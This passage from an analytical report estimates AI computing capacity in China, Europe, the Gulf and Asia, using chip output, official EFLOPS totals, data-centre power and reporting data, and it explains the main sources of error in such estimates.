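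Huawei's output, meanwhile, has grown faster than SemiAnalysis expected. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that Huawei would run out of foreign memory, and that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million, the same number that the *Wall Street Journal* reported as Huawei's own expectation:

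| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a type common in phones, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was almost right, but Huawei exceeded the chip output it implied by designing a chip that doesn't use HBM and by making its foreign HBM stock last longer. The new chip, the 950PR, has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and suits a narrower range of work. Each 950 also does less arithmetic than a 910C, so Huawei's computing power rises by only about two-thirds in 2026, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e, while its unit count almost doubles. The 2026 total is less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in the same year. Once the foreign stock is gone, Huawei will depend on CXMT,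 smuggled memory and designs that avoid HBM.

Chinese companies would own about 2.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, up from 1.16 million a year earlier, if they added Huawei's 880,000 H100e, roughly 100,000 H100e from Cambricon and one quarter of H200 sales. Including all the H200s in Hong Kong would raise the total to at most 2.8 million. Both figures leave out smuggled and rented chips and assume that Huawei sells everything it makes. They imply growth of 1.9 to 2.4 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for the world, so China's share by ownership would fall from about 6% to between 4% and 5.5%. Applying the world's growth rate to China would give a total of 3 million.

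## China's official computing figures and its power demand

Chinese officials publish a national total for AI computing power every few months. They can ask data-centre operators what they have installed, which outside researchers mostly can't, so the total is a useful check on estimates of how many chips China has bought, smuggled and made. The total for the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, while ChinaTalk estimated that China had the equivalent of 1.82 million. But officials don't explain what mix of hardware the total covers, and it is little help in working out how much electricity the chips need or how many of them are working.

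### Official totals since 2025

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Data Administration (NDA) provide most of the figures. Both use the term "intelligent computing" for AI capacity and measure it in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) or EFLOPS (10¹⁸).

The NDA's annual report, published in June, gave a figure of 1,590,000 PFLOPS for the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. A reader of ChinaTalk's chip count quoted the same number from an official speech of 23 March 2026 and asked whether it changed the estimate. The NDA's head, Liu Liehong, spoke about China's progress in AI at the China Development Forum that day, according to Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026).

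MIIT publishes figures more often. The earliest used here is 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (环球网, *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS*, 2025). The total was 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,185 EFLOPS in June (CCTV News, *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power*, 2026). The newest figure, for the end of September, is 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146% in a year, according to the state news agency Xinhua (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

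| End of | Official total | Origin | Equivalent in H100s at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | MIIT | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 EFLOPS (implied by the growth rate) | MIIT | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | NDA | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | MIIT | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 EFLOPS | National Institute of Data Development | 2.43 million |
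| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | MIIT | 2.62 million |

The two official figures for June 2026 differ by 10%, even before any uncertainty about how to convert them. The higher one comes from the head of a national data institute, who said that capacity had risen 50.9% since the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That growth rate matches a starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS, so the institute probably continued the NDA's series.

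MIIT is targeting 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Capacity would need to grow only 37% a year from September's total to reach that.

### Converting 1,590,000 PFLOPS

An H100 does 9.895 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The official total for the end of 2025 is 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second, which gives two possible results:

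if the total is in 16-bit operations: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.61 million H100e

if the total is in 8-bit operations: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.80 million H100e

The speech, as the reader quoted it, did not specify the numerical precision of its computing figure. According to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), the NDA's full report labels the figure FP16 (16-bit). MIIT used the same label for its June 2026 total, according to the Xinhua news agency (新华社, 2026). So 1.61 million is the better conversion. It is also comparable with H100e figures based on 8-bit rates, because most of the chips in China that can do 8-bit arithmetic do it at twice their 16-bit rate, as the H100 does.

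The chip counts also favour the 16-bit reading. Even the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports and Chinese-designed chips add up to 955,000 H100e, which is more than the whole country's total under the 8-bit reading. For Nvidia's chips, the label does not show whether officials used rates with sparsity, which are twice as high.

Older official figures are on a different scale. MIIT put the country's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later, its figure for intelligent computing was 788 EFLOPS. A ninefold increase is too large for half a year of growth, so the older figure was almost certainly in 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly (an H100 does about a fifteenth as many per second as at 16 bits). A definition from the Beijing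 Municipal Government and an official white paper from 2023 both specify 32-bit numbers for data-centre computing power.

Mixing the two scales can greatly overstate China's share of the world's computing power. *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023 年）* (2023), a white paper from the state research academy 中国信息通信研究院, forecast that the world's computing power of all kinds would exceed 3,000 EFLOPS by 2025. Dividing China's 1,590 EFLOPS by 3,000 would give it more than half of the world total. In H100e, China's 1.61 million is about 8% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

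### Which machines the total covers

China publishes its computing totals without listing the chips or sites counted. The category may be broad, since Beijing's definitions of "high-performance" computing include graphics, signal processing and physical simulation as well as AI. If the national total uses a similar definition, it includes gaming and workstation cards that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk leave out.

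The total depends on the counting method as well as the definition. The 2023 white paper estimates the world's AI computing power by multiplying each year's AI server shipments by the average performance of a server, then adding up six years of results. A national total calculated this way would include servers that were still in a warehouse or had no customer, and it would omit working servers more than six years old. A total based on operators' reports would avoid the first problem, but an operator may report what it has installed without checking how much of it runs.

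Some local figures also include unfinished capacity. Shenzhen's total of 62 EFLOPS in March 2025 covered systems "built and under construction", according to 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025), a later report by the same academy. The national figures refer to capacity reached by a given date, so they probably exclude unfinished systems. Anyone who adds up city and provincial announcements to check the national total is likely to include some.

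### Comparison with the chip counts

The official total for the end of 2025 is 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.82 million H100e for chips inside China, and 18% above the 1.36 million H100e left after excluding smuggled chips. The range for Chinese-designed chips alone is 540,000 H100e wide, more than twice the gap between the official total and either figure, which is too wide to conclude that officials count about half of the smuggled chips.

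Growth during 2025 is a better test because it does not depend on what China owned before. IDC put China's AI computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024. If that was the level at the end of the year, the official figure for 2025 implies an increase of 865 EFLOPS, or 874,000 H100e. The supply estimates for 2025 add up to almost the same amount, 871,000 H100e (530,000 from Huawei, 312,000 smuggled and 29,000 from Cambricon). Including the last H20s and chips from smaller Chinese designers would raise that total, but some of the year's chips were not yet installed by December.

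The timing of growth within the year matches chip supply less well. The official total rose by 802 EFLOPS between June and December, which would have required nearly a full year's supply of chips in six months. Some of that hardware probably arrived earlier but was counted late. MIIT has since described an automated national system for monitoring computing facilities, and better reporting would produce such jumps. The quarterly growth rates therefore don't reliably show how fast China is acquiring chips.

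IDC had also forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, as 谷 reported that February. The official total was 53% higher, either because China obtained more chips than IDC expected or because officials count more kinds of hardware than IDC does.

In the first nine months of 2026, the official total grew by about another million H100e. Chinese companies' new supply from Huawei, Cambricon and licensed H200s comes to about 1.07 million for the whole year, or about 800,000 in nine months. Smuggled chips and smaller designers could plausibly account for the difference.

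### Why China's share is larger in gigawatts

China has a larger share of the world's AI power capacity than of its computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of regional AI capacity, puts China at 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, based on Epoch AI's ownership data. With about 30 GW and 20 million H100e worldwide, that is 3.45 GW for one million H100e. If *c* is China's share of computing and *r* is the power China needs per H100e, relative to the rest of the world, then:

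China's share of power = *cr* ÷ (*cr* + 1 − *c*)

A 5% share of computing and an 11.5% share of power imply that *r* is about 2.5. With the 6% share of computing in Epoch AI's chip accounts, *r* would be 2.0. So China's chips need 2 to 2.5 times as much power as chips elsewhere for the same amount of computing.

American chips account for a large part of the difference, which Europe 2031 attributes to less efficient Chinese hardware. Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to meet export rules without cutting its power draw in proportion, and buyers in China could not legally import the efficient Blackwell chips that other countries were installing.

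| Nvidia chip | Power rating | H100e | Chip power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2.53 | 474 W |
| H100 | 700 W | 1.00 | 700 W |
| A100 | 400 W | 0.32 | 1,250 W |
| H20 | about 400 W | 0.15 | 2,670 W |

China bought about 1.5 million H20s. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for converting chip power to facility power, these chips would need 1.5 GW, over 40% of the 3.45 GW, while providing about a fifth of the computing. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its strength is fast memory.

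An analyst who uses an American chip's ratio of computing to power for China will underestimate power when calculating it from computing, and overestimate computing when calculating it from power. The table uses the forecast's figures and a peak overhead of 1.4.

| Ratio applied | Facility power per H100e | Power estimated for 1 million H100e | Computing estimated for 3.45 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the forecast for China | 3,450 W | 3.45 GW | 1.0 million H100e |
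| H100 | 2,061 W | 2.1 GW | 1.7 million H100e |
| B200 in a GB200 server | 1,157 W | 1.2 GW | 3.0 million H100e |

Using the B200's ratio makes both estimates wrong by a factor of three. The second error matters more in practice because analysts usually learn a site's power first, from satellite images and planning documents.

The 3.45 GW figure excludes smuggled chips, which are mostly efficient American models. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e, with power per H100e between the B200's and the H100's, brings the total to 4.2–4.8 GW. China would then have 14–16% of the world's AI power capacity and about 9% of its computing, counted by location.

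### Standard racks and electricity use

Official statistics also measure the size of China's data centres in standard racks of 2.5 kW each, so one cabinet full of AI servers can count as dozens of standard racks. China had 10.85 million standard racks in June 2025, according to 环球网, and over 13.73 million at the end of the year. Both figures cover data centres of every kind, so AI accounts for only part of them.

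The rack count offers a way to judge two conflicting estimates of China's data-centre electricity use. The IEA estimated that China accounted for 25% of the world's data-centre consumption in 2024. If that share also applied to the IEA's 2025 world total of 485 TWh, China would have used about 121 TWh, an average draw of 13.8 GW. The IDCA's figure for China is 8.5 GW, which also appears to be an average draw. If so, it would amount to 74 TWh a year.

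In mid-2025, China's racks had a combined rating of 27.1 GW. MIIT reported a year later that 71.4% of the country's racks were occupied, which would put the occupied racks' rating at 19.4 GW. Total power averaged 1.42 times IT power, so the IEA's share implies 9.7 GW of IT power, or 50% of the occupied racks' rating. The IDCA's figure implies 6.0 GW, or 31%. The IEA's estimate looks more plausible, because 50% is close to the 48% load factor in its global figures. Still, the occupancy rate comes from a different year than the rack rating, and the rack count may omit small server rooms that the IEA includes.

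If the occupied racks ran at their full rated power all year, China's data centres would use 241 TWh, twice the IEA-based figure. Multiplying racks by their rated power gives a higher figure because it measures how much electricity the buildings could use, whereas the IEA estimates actual use.

AI chips that need 4.5 GW at full load would use about 26 TWh a year if they averaged 65% of that power. This is roughly a fifth of the IEA-based total for 2025, and it would be less if many of the chips were idle.

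### How much capacity is idle

The belief that most of China's AI capacity stands unused spread in early 2025, when press reports said that as much as 80% of newly built capacity was idle. These reports relied largely on interviews and other media reports, not on a survey. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumes a 20% rate of use for all chips, although the press reports described only new capacity.

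Later evidence, from the state academy in November 2025, confirms the problem but includes no national rate or sample. The academy wrote that use of AI data centres varied widely, and singled out those that local governments and state investment companies had built. Its examples are successes, such as a centre in Ningbo with over 80% of its computing power in use and one in Lichuan that passed 80% within three months of launching a new service. Neither is likely to be typical, since the academy chose them to show what a good centre can do.

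The academy's account of demand suggests why computing centres could be half empty even as chips were scarce and the price of an H200 server in China tripled. Training a large model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more advanced chips. Many local centres have capacity in the hundreds of PFLOPS, and 100 PFLOPS is equivalent to only about 100 H100s. Such a centre can adapt a small model for a local hospital or factory, but it is of little use to a leading developer.

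Rates of "use" also measure different things. The 71.4% for racks is the number in use divided by the total, under the definition in Beijing Municipal Government documents, and it covers ordinary data centres as well. A rack counts as used even if its chips have no work. The academy's survey of industry practice found that a training cluster does well if it achieves 40–50% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic. Suppose a centre has rented out 80% of its chips, the customers run them 60% of the time, and they achieve 40% of the theoretical rate while running:

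80% × 60% × 40% ≈ 19%

This centre is 80% rented but delivers 19% of its capacity, so a claim that Chinese centres run at 20% means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

The NDA's national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule work on 110,000 PFLOPS, according to CCPIT, or 7% of the official total. Most of the other 93% presumably belongs to companies that assign their own work to it, so the 7% is not the share of capacity in use.

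### Counting buildings and power stations

Jiangsu province had 284 data centres operating at the end of 2025, with 65.5 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). They average 0.23 EFLOPS each, equivalent to about 230 H100s. Multiplying this average by the 1,129 facilities on the national platform gives 260 EFLOPS, a sixth of the official total. A single China Mobile centre in Harbin has 6.93 EFLOPS, according to the 2025 report by 中国信息通信研究院, which is about 30 times the Jiangsu average if both figures use the same precision.

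Counting only the largest sites gives just a rough idea of China's AI computing capacity. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, and 52 by June 2026. The 42 clusters must have held at least 420,000 chips. That many chips would equal 63,000 H100e if they were all H20s and about 320,000 if they were all Huawei 910Cs. The true number could be far higher, because a cluster of 100,000 chips counts the same as one of 10,000.

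China's generating capacity is even less informative about how much AI computing it has. The country has well over 3,000 GW, and the AI chips there would need less than 0.2% of that at full load. 郑 and 牟 write in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* that data centres in Hohhot, a city in Inner Mongolia, have some of the cheapest electricity in China, which attracts companies that train large models. But another gigawatt of wind power near Hohhot would not increase the number of chips in China, because export controls and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limit how many it can buy or make.

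## Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

For Europe, the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia, analysts mostly have to work with lists of announced projects and incomplete official data on data centres of every kind. They can fill the gaps with American ratios, or subtract the countries with better data from a world total. Applying AI's share of American data-centre capacity to Europe gives about five times too much AI capacity, and subtraction can leave an error larger than the estimate.

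### Europe's known AI sites

The scenario project Europe 2031 keeps a database of existing and announced AI data centres in Europe with at least 10 MW of power. If that figure refers to IT power, 10 MW is enough for about 6,800 H100s. The project expects these sites to reach around 2 GW by the end of 2026. It also assumes Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI capacity, down from the 6–7% analysts reported for early 2025.

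The two figures are only roughly consistent. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would need around 65 GW, and 2 GW is 3% of that. Differing definitions could explain the gap. If chips take three months to install, only about 54 GW would be running. If the 2 GW covers only IT power, cooling and power losses would raise it to between 2.4 and 2.8 GW. With both adjustments, Europe's share would be 4–5%.

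According to Europe 2031, the database may overstate capacity because some announced sites will never open. It may also understate capacity because some plans are secret, the compilers may have missed sites, and ordinary cloud data centres can also hold AI chips. The compilers think these errors partly cancel out. That is more plausible for 2031 than for the end of 2026, since a site due to open within months is usually well into construction and unlikely to be cancelled. Omissions are probably the larger problem for estimates of current capacity.

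The compilers expect ordinary cloud data centres to hold little AI hardware, but this is doubtful. The five American hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave own about 77% of the world's AI computing power. If they kept a tenth of it abroad, and half of that in Europe, they would have almost 4% of the world total there, close to Europe's entire estimated share. Some of it would be in named AI sites in the database, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google also install AI chips in their general cloud regions.

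In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less computing power combined than the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, across all its sites, were equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100e in February. If New Carlisle ran on those chips and had not grown much by June, Europe's major sites had less than 5% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is in line with the share given in Europe 2031, but both counts rely on public reports and would miss the same unreported chips.

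### What European operators must report

The European Commission requires operators to report yearly on any data centre in the European Union (EU) with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 340 H100s. They must report each location separately, even within one country. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024 and the second on 15 May 2025, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre trade association EUDCA.

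Operators report installed IT power, floor area, water use, reused heat, renewable energy, and the electricity used by the whole site and by its IT equipment. The European Commission publishes only aggregated data, on an online dashboard, so the public can't use it to find or measure a particular site. Operators have resisted fuller disclosure. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, names confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the main difficulties with the reporting rules.

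Many operators did not report. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted 770 data centres in the first round of reporting, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, had no usable reports.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
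| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Denmark | 58 | 17 | 29% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35% figure is rough. Of the 770 data centres, 162 were below the 500 kW threshold or did not state their power. The estimated total comes partly from a voluntary online directory, and nobody knows how many of its sites are large enough to have to report.

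Coverage is also poor in the Nordic countries, where Europe 2031 places most of Europe's current AI capacity. Sweden's operators reported only 7% of their data centres, and Norway and the United Kingdom are outside the EU. Scaling up every country's reports by the EU average would overestimate Germany by a factor of two and underestimate Sweden by a factor of five.

The reported figures contain large errors too. The average installed IT power was 17 MW per site, but the median was 1.3 MW. If the average were right, the 770 sites would have 13.1 GW in total, more than the 12.4 GW that the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives for all commercial data centres in the EU in 2025.

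Electricity use shows that the average installed power is wrong. The average site's IT equipment used 15.5 GWh in the year, which is a constant draw of 1.8 MW, or about 10% of the average installed power. The same calculation with medians gives 48%, which matches the load factor in the IEA's global data. The most likely explanation is that a few operators entered their power in the wrong unit, such as watts instead of kilowatts. A capacity estimate should therefore start from the medians or from energy use.

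Even complete and accurate reports would not show how much of the capacity is for AI, because they do not separate servers with GPUs from ordinary ones, as the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, pointed out. It recommended that operators report the two types separately and use only one measure of computing capacity within each type. Operators are also required to describe only the IT equipment they installed after 6 June 2024, but most of the world's AI computing power is newer than that.

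In a colocation data centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. These sites made up 54% of those reported in the first round. The rules require operators to collect server data from their tenants, but the Uptime Institute says this has proved unworkable. The operator filing the report may therefore not know which chips are inside.

These problems continued in the second round, which the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* described in September 2026 as compromised by worries about confidentiality. The Netherlands published its national data first and most openly, which made the errors easier to see.

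### The AI share of data-centre capacity

Official data cover data centres of all kinds, so an analyst might try to estimate Europe's AI capacity by applying the American AI share to the European total. McKinsey puts American capacity at 36 GW in 2025, counting hyperscalers and colocation. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of that year needed about 30 GW. If two-thirds of them were in the United States, they would need 20 GW, or 56% of American capacity. Allowing for chips not yet installed brings the share closer to half.

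Europe has 14.6 GW of data-centre capacity, counting 12.4 GW in the EU and the 2.2 GW that McKinsey gives for the United Kingdom. Its 5% share of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity is 1.5 GW, or about 10% of that total. Applying the American ratio, in which half of data-centre capacity is for AI, would give 7.3 GW, about five times too high. Even if Europe 2031 had missed half of Europe's AI capacity, this estimate would still be more than twice the true figure.

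The inventory of Xie and colleagues suggests an even larger error for the United Kingdom. They project that British AI data centres will use 8.1 TWh in 2030, 28 times as much as in 2024, which implies about 0.29 TWh in 2024. That is an average draw of 33 MW, or 1.5% of the country's data-centre capacity. American AI sites drew an average of 4.3 GW, or 12% of American capacity. Applying the American percentage to the United Kingdom would overestimate British AI electricity use eightfold. The inventory may have missed some British sites, but the two percentages would match only if it had missed seven-eighths of British AI electricity use.

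The difference arises mainly because Europe built many of its data centres for banks, businesses and ordinary cloud services. The European Commission's impact assessment puts the EU's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 20%, almost half the American share of 42%. Europe's share of AI capacity is only 5%, less than a tenth of the American share. Applying a global ratio of AI to total data-centre capacity would therefore overstate Europe's AI capacity, as an American ratio would, because American sites heavily influence the global average. McKinsey's estimate of that average is 54%, with AI accounting for 44 GW of the world's 82 GW of data-centre demand in 2025.

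### Site size, construction time and cooling

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database average 159 MW of IT power, and the largest are mostly American. Nobody has published a comparable average for European AI sites. The EU's 2,199 data centres of all kinds average 5.6 MW (12.4 GW in total), and only about a third of those that reported had more than 2 MW.

AI sites are much larger than ordinary data centres everywhere, so these European figures are too low to use for AI. In the inventory of Xie and colleagues, AI sites make up 4% of all data centres in 2030 but have 29% of the capacity. They average 124 MW, and the rest average about 12 MW. The four largest AI sites are all in the United States, so the 124 MW world average is probably too high for most other countries.

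Smaller sites are also easier to miss, and Europe 2031's 10 MW threshold reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Fifty AI sites of 8 MW each would add 400 MW to Europe's total, a fifth of the expected 2 GW, but all would be too small for the database.

Construction times vary less, but still enough for an estimate to put a site in the wrong year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator takes to go from approval to running its first chips. The table applies their estimates to a site approved in January 2025.

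| Country | Time to first operation | First chips running |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | November 2026 |
| United States | 24 months | January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | November 2027 |
| South Korea | 40 months | May 2028 |
| Germany | 42 months | July 2028 |

An analyst who used the American figure for Germany would count each site 18 months too early. If German authorities approved 200 MW a year, the estimate of operating capacity would always be 300 MW too high.

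These times leave out early planning and land permits, so the wait after a public announcement can be much longer. They also average sites that wait for a grid connection with sites that generate their own power at first. McKinsey puts the average wait for a grid connection alone at more than four years, and at up to a decade in some markets. The longer figures are more appropriate for countries that do not allow large on-site gas generators.

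Individual cases can exaggerate the differences. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast Abilene, where the first 147 MW had power after 13 months, with a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai that the American company Colt took six years to open. But they measured the six years from Colt's purchase of the land, which can happen long before construction starts. This shows that an Indian project can take a very long time, but the ratio of about 5.5 between the two times is not a reliable guide to other Indian sites.

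The error from cooling is the smallest of the four. In the EU's first reporting round, the average site used 1.28 times as much electricity as its IT equipment. The ratio of the medians is higher, at 1.48, probably because small sites are less efficient. Google's annual average is 1.09. German law requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach 1.3 or less within two years, so new AI sites there should be more efficient than existing ones.

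Hot countries need more cooling, as McKinsey notes for Singapore, but few measured values exist for AI sites in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. An industry pact in Europe allows new data centres a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.4 in warmer climates and 1.3 elsewhere, a difference of 8%. Even if a Gulf site needed 1.5 at its peak and an analyst assumed 1.2, as Epoch AI does for American hyperscalers, the estimate of facility power would be only 20% too low, whereas a wrong AI share can cause an error of several hundred per cent.

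### Announced and operating capacity in the Gulf and Asia

The largest announced AI project in the Gulf is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) announced a 5 GW campus, starting with 1 GW. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project and is partnering with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies on the first phase, Stargate UAE.

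By late 2026, builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, and commissioning (testing power and cooling before normal operation) was about to start, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A smaller Emirati project, a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, is further along. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that a G42 subsidiary was preparing to hand it over.

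| Project | Announced | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 200 MW built, entering commissioning |
| Ajman AI data centre, UAE | 100 MW | Built, awaiting handover |
| Colt data centre, Mumbai | 100 MW | Open, six years after the land purchase |

Only 4% of the Abu Dhabi campus had been built, and none of it was in normal operation yet. With GB200 servers, 200 MW of IT power would provide about 240,000 H100e, and 5 GW would provide six million. An analyst who counted all the announced capacity as existing would attribute more computing power to this one project than all Chinese companies own.

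The UAE is revising its plan for the rest of the campus after Iranian attacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The later phases will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. But G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Smaller, scattered sites would be harder to find in satellite images, and analysts could not count cooling units hidden below ground. The location of Stargate UAE was not public until April 2026, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map. The war also created a gap between installed and working capacity. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Ownership data would still include any AI chips there, even if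 they were not working.

Europe 2031 lists announced gigawatt-scale projects totaling 5 GW in the UAE, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, 5 GW in India and 4 GW in South Korea. Together they come to 17.5 GW, almost four times the 4.5 GW of AI capacity that Xie and colleagues found outside North America in 2024.

Much of Malaysia's growth is in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. The best available comparison for the country is with the inventory's projection, in which Xie and colleagues expect AI electricity use to rise 8.1-fold between 2024 and 2030. By that projection, use in 2024 was about 12% of the 2030 level.

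| Country | Growth in AI electricity use, 2024 to 2030 | Share already in use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.6-fold | 63% |
| Netherlands | 1.7-fold | 60% |
| United States | 4.7-fold | 21% |
| Malaysia | 8.1-fold | 12% |
| India | 9.7-fold | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 28-fold | 4% |

Applying the American share to the other countries would give poor estimates. It would double the estimate of India's AI electricity use in 2024 and give a third of the correct figure for Singapore, where land and power are scarce. The projections already allow for some projects failing or opening late, so the gap between raw announcements and operating sites is even wider.

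### Why announcements overstate and small sites go missing

An announcement usually gives the size a campus may reach after many years and several phases. It may also describe capacity that another announcement has already covered. For example, Stargate UAE's 1 GW is part of the 5 GW campus, so a list that counts both separately would total 6 GW. At least six companies are involved, and each can issue its own press release.

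Developers also apply for more power than they will use. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay for them. If that rate applied to a country with 3 GW of applications that cost nothing to file, only about 1 GW would be serious, and some of that would be years from opening. Delays affect firm projects too. McKinsey reports that permits, grid connections, public opposition and rising power demand could delay up to half of the world's data-centre capacity due in 2026.

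Governments can announce programmes before any sites exist. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories, a plan to support very large computing centres. A year later, no construction had begun. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has pledged up to €75 billion for a 5 GW network in France. Counting this pledge as current capacity would more than triple Europe's expected total of 2 GW.

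Small sites are easy to miss because few people have a reason to announce them. A company that adds a few hundred GPUs to a data centre it already owns may need no new permit or grid connection, and the building looks the same from above. The EU's 12.4 GW figure excludes private enterprise sites, which include most dedicated facilities for high-performance computing.

Overstatements and understatements of national capacity do not reliably cancel. A list of announcements is very likely to overstate capacity in the UAE, where one campus accounts for most of the announced total. A list of known AI sites is more likely to understate capacity in a country with many universities, banks and small cloud companies but no famous project. Recording operating, unfinished and announced capacity separately removes most of the overstatement, but it doesn't add the small sites that the list missed.

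### Estimating the rest of the world by subtraction

The residual method subtracts known capacity from a world total, so it doesn't require a search for small sites. Suppose the world estimate is 20 million H100e, with a standard error of 20%, and the United States estimate is 14 million, with a standard error of 15%. (A standard error is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth.) The residual for all other countries is 6 million H100e.

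The errors are 4 million for the world and 2.1 million for the United States. If they are independent, the error of the residual is:

√(4² + 2.1²) ≈ 4.5 million H100e

The standard error is 75% of the residual, although neither of the original estimates had an error above 20%. One standard error on either side of the residual gives a range of 1.5 to 10.5 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, this implies a 9% chance of a value below zero, even though the true value cannot be negative.

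Errors in the world and American totals may not be independent, because analysts often derive both from the same chip prices. A wrong price moves both totals in the same direction. If Nvidia's chips were 10% cheaper than assumed, the same revenue would correspond to 11% more chips. The world total would rise to 22.2 million and the American total to 15.6 million, so the residual would rise by only 11%, to 6.7 million. If the same 11% error affected the world total alone, the residual would rise by 37%, to 8.2 million.

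With a correlation of *r* between the errors, the calculation becomes:

error of the residual = √(4² + 2.1² − 2*r* × 4 × 2.1)

| Correlation | Error of the residual | As a share of 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.4 million H100e | 89% |
| 0 | 4.5 million H100e | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 million H100e | 58% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 million H100e | 44% |
| 1 | 1.9 million H100e | 32% |

Even if the errors in the world and American estimates were perfectly correlated, the residual would still have an error of 32%, because the world estimate has a larger error in H100e. The correlation should be high if the analyst divided one sales model between countries, and lower if the American total came from satellite images and permits. An independent estimate of American capacity is better evidence about the United States, but it makes the residual less certain.

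Subtracting more regions makes the error even larger relative to what remains. China had about 1.8 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, and Europe's 5% of the world total would be one million. The table assumes that all errors are independent, with standard errors of 0.4 million for China and 0.3 million for Europe.

| What remains | Estimate | Error | Error as a share of the estimate |
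|---|---|---|---|
| World without the United States | 6.0 million H100e | 4.5 million | 75% |
| Also without China | 4.2 million H100e | 4.5 million | 108% |
| Also without Europe | 3.2 million H100e | 4.5 million | 142% |

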